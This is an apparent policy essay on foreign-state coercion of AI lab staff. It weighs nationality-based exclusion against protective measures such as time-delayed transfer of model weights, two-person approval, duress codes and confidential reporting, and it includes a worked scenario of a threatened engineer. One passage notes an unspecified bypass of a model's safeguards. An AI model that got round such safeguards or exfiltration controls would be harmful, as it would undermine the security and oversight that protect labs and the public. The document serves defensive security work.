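
For 18 days in June 2026, the US government came close to imposing such a rule on one lab. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, anywhere, including the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

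A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, rather than worry about the staff, seems to have prompted the order. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round the safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about this weakness. Late in the month the department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

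Restrictions on foreigners could return. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order.

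Nobody has published an estimate of how much those 18 days set back Anthropic's research, so the episode can't give us a figure for the harm of exclusion. It does show how blunt such a rule is, because the order treated an engineer from Toronto the same as one from Shanghai, while an American with parents in Shanghai kept her legal right to use the models.

### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

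The best evidence on how Chinese-born scientists react to official suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. It prosecuted people but did not bar anyone by nationality, so it provides only indirect evidence of the effects of exclusion.

The US Department of Justice had serious reasons for its China Initiative. According to the department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, though this figure counts allegations rather than convictions.

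The US Justice Department's China Initiative drifted towards universities and led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of the charges concerned undeclared foreign ties, not theft. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, was the most prominent person convicted. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, 371 days after it began. The department closed the Initiative a month later, conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

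According to ChinaFile, Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas whose case also collapsed, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars for legal fees from relatives in China and members of his church. A programme meant to reduce Chinese leverage over scientists therefore left him in debt to relatives whom Chinese officials could pressure.

House appropriators voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to tell the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies, but lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after 82 groups backed a letter against it (Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, thinks a version of the programme has returned under no official name. He said in June 2026 that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply, though most investigations had not led to charges (Samson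 (2026), in *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

### Fear, output and departures

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, covering the last months of the China Initiative and the weeks after it ended.

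| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Have considered looking for work elsewhere | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | over a third |

The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread, but it measures the extent poorly, partly because frightened people had more reason to answer. Two of its five authors chair the research committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that campaigned against the Initiative. Considering a move is also much easier than making one, and there is no earlier survey to compare the results with.

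The same paper found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that about half went to China or Hong Kong. These figures start eight years before the Initiative began, so they don't measure its effect alone, although campaigners often present the rise as its result. Departures grew by about 10 percent a year on average, while China was spending heavily to attract scientists and the number of Chinese-born scientists in America was growing. The increase was steepest after 2018, which fits the campaigners' account, but the pandemic also began in those years, so the timing doesn't show that the Initiative was the cause. Those who left were still a small fraction of the total.

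*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* is better designed because it has a comparison group. It examined investigations into scientists' foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, began in 2018. After they began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and with less impact, than similar scientists whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost NIH funding for several years, and most said the investigations had damaged their research. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the pandemic disrupted work with China more than work with countries such as Germany. Some of the lost output was also joint work with Chinese institutions, which people worried about security might want to end.

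Evidence about AI researchers is more reassuring. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers were still in the United States after six years, a loss of about 2 percent a year. Those years included the second half of the Initiative and the tension that followed. Supporters of restrictions can fairly say that researchers do not leave as soon as they come under suspicion. But these 100 people already had American careers, and many had good jobs at companies that needed no federal grants. The study does not include students who never came. None of the 87 faced a rule that barred them from their own work, which is a stronger reason to leave than an unfriendly atmosphere.

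Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote on his website that Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, accounted for about 40 percent of his decision, and that he believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with them. This is one person's account, and he had other reasons for leaving. The United States lost little because he joined another Western lab, but a rule covering every American lab would have prevented that move.

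### How many people a nationality rule removes

The estimate for the leading labs assumed that 1,000 people have decisive access and that 200 of them have close relatives within a coercing state's reach. Suppose the government bars citizens of the five states in the GATE Act from this work. If 150 of the 1,000 are citizens of those states, and 120 of those 150 have relatives within reach (both figures are invented), the rule removes 150 people, 30 of whom were never exposed. It leaves 80 exposed people in place, such as naturalised Americans, Saudis, and the American-born engineer with in-laws in Chengdu.

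With the middle values, each exposed person has a one-in-1,000 chance of being threatened each year, and 15 percent of those threatened comply. Over five years the rule would prevent 120 × 0.001 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.09 coerced insiders. Dividing the 150 people removed by 0.09 gives about 1,700 removed for each coerced insider prevented.

| Yearly chance of a threat | Share who comply | Coerced insiders prevented in five years | Coerced insiders missed | People removed per insider prevented |
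|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15% | 0.009 | 0.006 | about 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.06 | about 1,700 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 170 |
| 1% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.6 | about 60 |

In every row, the rule misses 40 percent of the coerced insiders because 80 of the 200 exposed people keep their access. The true share would be higher if the state put more pressure on those 80 after the others lost access.

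A supporter of the rule can reply that 1,700 unfair removals could still be worth it, because a single theft might be a disaster. Suppose each removal costs $5 million in lost work and recruitment (another invented figure), or $750 million for all 150. Only a quarter of those who comply deliver anything decisive, so the rule prevents 0.0225 thefts in five years and pays for itself only if one theft does more than $33 billion of damage. If threats are ten times as common, the break-even damage falls to $3.3 billion, which is not absurd for the theft of a method that might save a rival a year. So the disagreement is mostly about how often states threaten lab staff.

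Confining the rule to people with access to model weights would remove fewer researchers, about 15 if 100 people have access. The number removed for each insider prevented would stay the same, however, unless officers know who has access and target them.

The rule would also stop some paid and willing spies, who are more common than coerced ones in the known cases. It would have kept Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, away from Google's chip secrets. It would not have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who sold Twitter users' details to Saudi Arabia, which is not on the GATE Act's list. Alfozan had a green card, so even a rule against all foreigners would have missed him if it used the usual definition in export law, which leaves out permanent residents.

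CSIS's *Intellectual Property Protection and Open Academic Exchange* describes a survey of 160 reported instances of Chinese espionage. The survey found that people who were not Chinese nationals, usually US citizens, carried out 26 percent of them, sometimes unwittingly. Their share among insiders was presumably higher, since such surveys also count hackers who work from China.

### How exclusion can weaken security

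Exclusion gives people a reason to hide their ties. An engineer who would lose her project because of her husband's parents may not mention them, and that silence can be used against her, just as an undeclared contract can. A rule based on passports leaves little to hide, because employers already check whether staff may legally work, but it doesn't cover relatives. A rule based on relatives would be better targeted but much easier to evade.

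Victims may also stop asking for help. During the China Initiative, FBI agents spoke on campuses about how to report foreign ties. ChinaFile reports that Freedom House found this made Chinese students warier of telling the police when Chinese officials harassed them. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the reports that people did not make. Someone who favours exclusion could argue that an employee without access has nothing to give away, so her silence does the lab little harm. That argument does not cover the 80 exposed people who stay, whose reports the lab needs and who would have watched what happened to their colleagues.

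The home state may gain the expertise as well. A Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. If every leading lab has the same rule, she may have to return to China with what she knows, and officials there can question her whenever they like and stop her from leaving again. The usual example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. American officials revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

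Qian was exceptional, and a lab could avoid much of this danger by applying a rule only to new hires or by moving current staff to other work on full pay. A researcher who goes home brings her knowledge only once, whereas a coerced insider could supply it for years. But the returning researcher also brings decades of future work. Beijing now requires leading AI staff to get approval to travel, which suggests that it values this future work highly.

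## What protects an employee under threat without excluding anyone?

An AI lab cannot stop state officers from visiting a threatened employee's family, but it can help her most by arranging its systems so that she cannot hand over the most valuable material alone, and by letting her ask for help without losing her job. Banks have used the first defence since the nineteenth century, and there is some evidence that it protects the families of staff as well as the money. There is much less evidence for the second.

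Each measure interrupts a different step of a coercion attempt.

| Step | What interrupts it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right person | Less publicity about who has access | Many names are already public |
| Reaching her | Safer travel, or meeting relatives elsewhere | Officials can still phone |
| Holding something she values | Permanent residence, visas for relatives, help with debts | Relatives may be unable or unwilling to leave |
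| Making the demand | Briefing staff in advance, sanctions on officials | Local officers have little to fear from sanctions |
| Getting her to deliver | Time delays, split control, narrower access | Does not cover what she remembers |
| Keeping it secret | Confidential reporting, police contacts | She may fear for her family |

### What banks learned from tiger kidnapping

In a tiger kidnapping, a gang takes a bank worker's relatives hostage and sends the worker in to fetch the money. The gang stalks its victims beforehand, which gives the crime its name. The National Crime Agency's *Kidnap and extortion*, a British police guide, stresses that the gang expects the person it coerces to have "immediate and unrestricted access" to what it wants.

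A time lock removes that access by keeping a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination. In May 1875 a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and told him to open the vault. He could not, because the bank had fitted a time lock a few days earlier, and the gang left without harming the family. In *Kent Robbery*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) described time locks as a measure that "protects the families of bank managers".

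But a gang can wait for the lock to open. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), which sets out the views of the consultancy Control Risks, reports that recorded British cases rose from seven in 2001 to 20 in 2006. Most began at the employee's home in the evening or at night, and the robbery often followed the next day. Control Risks found that time locks worked less well against these gangs than against other robbers, as did on-site dual control, which requires two people in the building to open a safe together. The gangs picked employees who could talk colleagues into helping, more often supervisors than senior managers.

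Two robberies show how split control can fail. In Belfast in 2004, a gang held relatives of two Northern Bank officials at the same time, and the two men wheeled out £26.5 million. In Dublin in 2009, a Bank of Ireland employee showed colleagues a photograph of the hostages being held at gunpoint, and they helped him collect €7.6 million. Control Risks therefore favoured keeping the other key-holders at a different location and having a duress procedure, an agreed way for staff to signal that someone is threatening them.

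Irish banks went further and agreed a protocol with the police under which no money would leave a branch until the bank had told the police, however serious the hostage situation, according to a press article quoted in Schneier's *Organized Crime in Ireland Evolves As Security Increases*. The banks later agreed to limit how much cash staff could reach, hoping that this would help threatened employees follow the protocol (The Irish Times, *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed*). Boxes on cash vans opened only if trackers and cameras confirmed that the van was in the right place at the right time (The Irish Times, *The tiger robbery returns to Dublin*).

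Ireland's justice minister gave Dáil Éireann (2013), the lower house of parliament, police figures on tiger kidnappings at companies that had signed up to the protocols. The last figure runs to November.

| 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The fall after 2011 is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the cause is uncertain. The protocol already existed in 2009, when the justice minister criticised Bank of Ireland for ignoring it, so having rules was not enough. Courts had also begun giving some gang members sentences of more than ten years. Gangs had started to target post offices, where they expected weaker safes, and any post office outside the protocols would be missing from the count.

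Pharmacies provide more evidence that delays deter people who rely on threats, although robbers there threaten the staff directly. From September 2015, British Columbia required pharmacies to keep narcotics in safes with a delay of at least five minutes and to post signs saying so. Pharmacy robberies in Vancouver fell more than 80 percent below the level earlier trends predicted, though there was no clear change on Vancouver Island, which had few to begin with. Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies* (2024) reported ten pharmacy robberies in Toronto so far that year, down from 60 by the same point in 2023.

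People disagreed more about whether refusing to pay protects hostages. Michael McDowell, then Ireland's justice minister, said that banks which paid gangs were endangering lives. The bank officials' union replied that its members' lives were already at risk (The Irish Times' *McDowell warns banks against paying ransoms*). Both had a point, since paying one gang encourages the next, but refusing puts the family being held at risk. If a gang knows about a lock beforehand, it has less reason to take hostages, which avoids much of this conflict.

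### A time lock for model weights

A lab could apply the same idea to its model weights. It might hold any large transfer out of its secure systems for three days while a security team in another office checked the request. The engineer could then truthfully tell the officer that she cannot copy the file and that other people would see her try.

This protects her father only if the officer believes her. So the lab should publish the rule, as pharmacies do with signs, but say as little as possible about who has access.

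Two-person approval, which Anthropic already requires for access to its model weights, blocks an employee's request until a second employee agrees. The second should work elsewhere and be hard for the first to identify, since a threatened employee might otherwise persuade a friend to agree.

A duress code would help an employee who is being forced to approve a login for hackers, which is the most likely way for coercion to lead to the theft of a model. Some bank safes accept a special code that starts the time delay and sends a silent alarm. An engineer could have a similar code that appears to approve the login but gives access to nothing important and alerts the security team. The danger is that the officer coercing her may work out what happened, so the engineer should decide for herself whether to use the code.

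The comparison with banks has three limits. A tiger kidnapping is usually over within a day, while an officer can come back to an engineer's father every month for years. The police in Dublin could try to rescue the hostages, but in Shanghai the police may be the ones making the threat. And an employer can't lock up a training method that an engineer remembers, as a bank can lock up its cash.

For knowledge, the nearest equivalent is to tell fewer people. OpenAI has used "information tenting", which limits staff to projects they are cleared for. While it was developing its o1 model, only colleagues with access could discuss the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. An engineer outside the tent has little to tell an officer about the project. But researchers often solve problems by hearing about each other's work, so every tent hinders the lab's research to some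 extent.

### Making it safe to report

A confidential reporting channel makes it harder for a state to keep an attempt at coercion secret. The person who receives reports should be outside the employee's management chain and should tell as few people as possible. The lab should promise in writing that reporting a threat will not by itself cost anyone a job, a promotion or visa sponsorship. It should brief all staff on this before anyone needs it, to avoid singling out people with relatives in particular countries.

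The lab will probably need to pause the employee's access to its most sensitive systems, and it should keep her on full pay while it does. The pause protects her too, since she can no longer deliver what the officer wants. If she is on an H-1B visa, US rules require the employer to keep paying her wage when it gives her no work, and dismissing her would put her right to stay in the US at risk.

If the lab pauses access only for employees who report threats, anyone who notices that an employee's access is paused can guess that she reported one. The lab could disguise these pauses by also suspending the access of a few randomly chosen employees every month, though some work would be lost.

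There are limits to what a lab can promise an employee who reports a threat. A court can demand the lab's records, only prosecutors can decide whether to charge someone who has already passed on a secret, and hackers might find the report. In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation. Anthropic described the data accessed as business contacts and basic account records. A list of employees who have reported threats from a home state would be very valuable to that state, so the lab should keep it off its ordinary systems.

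In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept an important concern from their boss. A common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. A threatened employee may also fear retaliation, as ICIJ's dissidents did. Even without being threatened, most staff in MITRE's experiment did not report a fake recruiter.

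An employee under threat can reasonably fear being blamed. Police arrested Chris Ward, one of the two Northern Bank officials whom the gang had threatened, about a year after the robbery, and prosecutors charged him with taking part in it, relying on a suspicious change to the work rota. At trial nearly three years later, prosecutors accepted that management had made the change by chance and offered no evidence, and the judge acquitted him. A lab employee who comes forward will want to know that her employer won't treat her as a suspect.

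### Comparison with a nationality rule

The middle guesses for the leading labs imply an expected 0.15 coerced insiders over five years. The nationality rule would prevent 0.09 of these cases by removing 150 people from sensitive work. If safer reporting halved the share of threatened staff who comply, from 15 to 7.5 percent, it would prevent 0.075 cases without removing anyone.

The comparison is even better for successful thefts if time delays and narrower access also cut the chance of delivery from 25 to 10 percent.

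| Policy | Expected thefts in five years | People removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0 |
| Nationality rule | 0.015 | 150 |
| Safer reporting, delays and narrower access | 0.0075 | 0 |

Nobody has measured either effect, so the table shows only how well the protective measures would need to work. If they had no effect on compliance and cut delivery only to 20 percent, expected thefts would be 0.03, twice as many as under the nationality rule. Time delays would also hinder paid spies of any nationality, but safe reporting would not.

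### Travel and publicity

NCSC, the US counterintelligence centre, advises researchers to wipe their phones and laptops before going abroad, use a separate phone and email account if they can, and never leave devices unattended. An employee visiting her home country needs more protection because an officer there can demand her passwords. The lab should switch off her remote access until she returns, so that nobody can use her passwords to get into its systems. It should also replace any phone that officials have held, even briefly. An empty phone may look odd, so a modest one with family photographs and ordinary messages is probably safer.

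The lab and the traveller can agree on times for her to check in, and on whom to call if she misses one. These contacts might include a local lawyer, her spouse and, if she is a citizen of the country where she works, its embassy. Check-ins shorten the time before anyone notices that something is wrong, though they cannot prevent an exit ban. She should decide beforehand how long the lab should wait after a missed check-in before raising the alarm, since a dead battery is a much more likely cause than an arrest.

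Meeting her parents in a third country avoids the home state's border officers. Japan or Australia might be a better choice than Thailand, even though an engineer is much less likely than a dissident to be a target in Southeast Asia. The region is one of those where physical repression is most common, and Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) attributes the cases there partly to pressure and economic incentives from Beijing. The plan fails if her parents cannot get passports, or if her US visa has expired and she would have to renew it in China.

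Less publicity makes it harder for a state to work out whom to threaten. A lab could credit a team instead of individuals when it releases a model, and ask staff not to describe their access on LinkedIn. But it cannot withdraw names it has already published, and researchers need public credit to build a career. Public credit also helps them immigrate, because the US green card for people of "extraordinary ability" requires evidence such as publications, awards and a leading role in important organisations. A private letter from the employer to the immigration authorities could replace some of that evidence, but not all.

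### Reducing what the state can use

Permanent residence helps because the employee no longer has to renew a visa in her home country and can lose her job without losing her right to stay. People born in China face a long wait for a green card, but an employee whose spouse was born elsewhere can often use the spouse's country of birth instead, which may shorten the wait by years.

The government could also let people renew work visas without leaving the United States. The State Department did this routinely for many workers until 2004, when it stopped because of new fingerprinting rules. A small pilot in 2024 showed that it could do so again. Extending the pilot to Chinese citizens would remove one reason for risky trips. Officials would lose the chance to interview applicants abroad, but they could interview them in San Francisco instead.

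Helping relatives to leave would weaken the state's leverage more than anything else. A US citizen aged 21 or over can sponsor parents for green cards with no yearly cap. A permanent resident cannot sponsor parents at all, and a citizen's brothers and sisters wait many years for a green card. The engineer's father might not want to leave his friends and his doctor at 70, his government could refuse him a passport, and her brother would still be there even if her father moved.

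Money can remove some kinds of leverage. A lab could lend an employee enough to clear a scholarship debt, or replace a parent's pension if officials stop it. Replacing a pension needs care, because an officer who learns that the lab will pay has less reason to think the threat has failed, and may ask for something that money cannot replace.

Someone who wants to leave a talent program needs her own lawyer, because a company's lawyers represent the company and what she tells them may end up with the authorities. NCSC urges full disclosure of talent-plan membership and foreign contracts, but her lawyer should first check whether she has signed any false statement, such as a certificate for a federal grant, since a disclosure could then be evidence against her. After that she can give notice under the contract, return unspent money and keep copies of everything. If the contract forbids her to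 reveal it, the lawyer can advise on whether that clause is enforceable where she lives.

### What police and governments can offer

A threatened employee can contact these services:

- United States: the FBI, through a local field office or its tip line, 1-800-CALL-FBI
- Britain: the police, on 999 in an emergency, making clear that the report concerns kidnap or blackmail
- Canada: the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's national security tip line
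- Australia: the National Security Hotline, which passes reports to the police and the domestic intelligence service

In Britain, the police can get help day or night from the National Crime Agency's Anti Kidnap and Extortion Unit. The unit is experienced in keeping hostages alive, but its published examples concern criminals, not foreign governments.

In August 2026 Germany's domestic intelligence service opened a helpline that comes closer to what a coerced researcher needs. It serves people under threat from authoritarian home countries, according to Reuters' *German spy agency opens helpline for those exiled from Russia, China*. The service addresses its brochure to dissidents, journalists and LGBTQ people, so an engineer who has never criticised her government might think the helpline isn't for her. The service also wants callers to help it analyse how repressive states work, but a frightened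 caller may care more about protection than about being a source.

No government appears to have published an evaluation of whether such services make callers or their relatives safer. Police can investigate threats made on their own territory, warn the employee about what may come next, and record that she came forward early. They cannot protect her relatives in another country.

That early record could matter in court. US courts accept duress as a defence only if someone faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable chance to avoid committing the crime. An engineer who had a week to call the FBI would probably fail that test, and a threat to her brother's licence would not qualify.

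Immigration systems can discourage people from seeking help. CIVICUS's *Transnational repression* (2026) argues that democratic host states increasingly enable repression through their asylum and immigration systems, and Freedom House warns that the problem can grow when governments step up enforcement and weaken due process. The United States offers the U visa to victims of crimes such as extortion who help investigators, but Congress capped it at 10,000 main applicants a year, and the queue is years long.

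Consular help depends on citizenship. If Chinese police detain an employee who is an American citizen, she can ask to see an American consul, though China may refuse if it regards her as Chinese. An employee with only a green card is not entitled to American consular help, and neither is an employee's father who is a Chinese citizen in China.

Freedom House recommends sanctions and visa bans against officials who engage in transnational repression. These might deter a minister whose children study in London, but would hardly affect a district police officer with no foreign property or travel plans. A US visa policy announced in 2021 after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi targets people who threaten journalists, activists and other perceived dissidents, or their families. Read strictly, it would not cover an officer who threatened an engineer's family to get training code,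 so the State Department would need to widen it.

### The engineer's first 72 hours

Suppose the polite officer's call to the engineer in San Francisco ends at seven on a Monday evening. Her father is frightened, her brother's licence is up for renewal next month, and she has a ticket home for the holidays.

Her first choice is how to respond when the officer asks her, during the call, to promise to take his next one. A flat refusal might anger him, while a promise makes the next request harder to turn down. She can truthfully say, without committing to anything, that she is always glad to talk to her father and that company rules stop her from discussing work.

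That evening she writes down the time, the officer's name if he gave one, and his exact words, on paper or on a device she doesn't use to talk to her family. She shouldn't ring her father back to ask what happened, though she is tempted to, because someone may be listening and anything he tells her could get him into trouble. A short, ordinary message saying it was nice to see him is safer.

Next she has to decide whom to tell. Her husband is an obvious choice, as long as he doesn't mention it to his relatives in China. On Tuesday morning she calls a lawyer who handles both criminal and immigration cases. The lawyer confirms that she broke no American law by answering the phone, and asks whether she has ever told the officer or anyone connected with him anything confidential. She hasn't. If she had, the lawyer would talk to prosecutors before she gave anyone a full account.

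The hardest choice is whether to tell the lab, because the officer might punish her family if he finds out. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance he punishes her brother because she gives him nothing. If she also reports the call, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that he learns of it, and a 50 percent chance that learning of it makes him punish a family he would otherwise have left alone. Reporting then adds 2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.5 × the remaining 80 percent), raising the risk to 22 percent. The 5 percent would be much higher at a lab that leaks. But on any similar figures, most of the danger to her family comes from refusing him, which she has to do anyway if she is not going to steal.

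The exception is if she thinks she can refuse quietly and never hear from him again. She has some hope of that, given the evidence from Uyghur communities that police back off from people who resist. But a report made after the third call looks worse than one made after the first, and without the lab's help she would still have access to whatever he asks for next. On balance she should report if the lab has a channel she trusts. If it doesn't, she and her lawyer could go to the FBI first.

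She reports on Tuesday afternoon, in person. The lab tells only its head of insider risk and one lawyer. It pauses her access to unreleased models that evening, as part of its usual random rotation, and leaves her other work unchanged. It does not ask her to give the officer false information, which could endanger her father and is not a company's job.

On Wednesday her lawyer arranges a meeting with the FBI. The agents may ask her to keep talking to the officer so they can learn what his service wants. William Sebold agreed to something similar in 1939. She is free to refuse and has a strong reason to, because her father is in Shanghai. She can instead give them her notes and agree to report further calls.

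She also decides whether to go home for the holiday. The officer could reach her there, and an exit ban could stop her from leaving. If she cancels her ticket on the day he calls, he may connect the two. She can wait a week or two and then tell her father she has to stay for a product launch. He can repeat this honestly because he believes it.

On Thursday afternoon, just inside the 72 hours, her father calls again with the officer beside him. This time he wants to know which of her colleagues work on the new model. She says that she is not on that project and cannot discuss colleagues. If he threatens her brother openly, she will want a recording. California normally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded, but makes an exception for someone gathering evidence of extortion. Her lawyer should confirm beforehand that the exception covers a call like this.

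By Thursday evening she has given the officer nothing he can use against her. Her brother may still lose his licence next month, and nobody in San Francisco can prevent that. The lab can offer to lend him money through her and begin work on her green card. If she had given the officer two names, he could now also threaten to tell her employer. She could still report it, and the lab should treat her very differently from someone who sold the names.

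### What the labs already do

Labs have publicly known measures against spies, but few specifically for coerced staff. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. It also warns staff about offers of money and agents who use romance. Staff learn not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe their whiteboards. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. None of the scenarios the Journal describes involves police visiting an employee's parents to pressure the employee.

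Restrictions on access are better documented. Besides its tents, OpenAI keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled code repositories and has insider-risk specialists on its security team. NDTV reports that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Former staff complained that for years anyone who could open the main code repository could see the details of projects unrelated to their jobs. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Anthropic's two-person approval and its limits on outgoing data are also public.

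No leading lab is publicly known to promise to protect the jobs of staff who report a threat, help move their relatives abroad, or pay for independent lawyers for people leaving talent programs. Some may do these things privately. A lab has good reason not to reveal which families it has helped, but it could announce that help exists without naming anyone. Employees who don't know about the help are unlikely to ask for it when their families are pressured.
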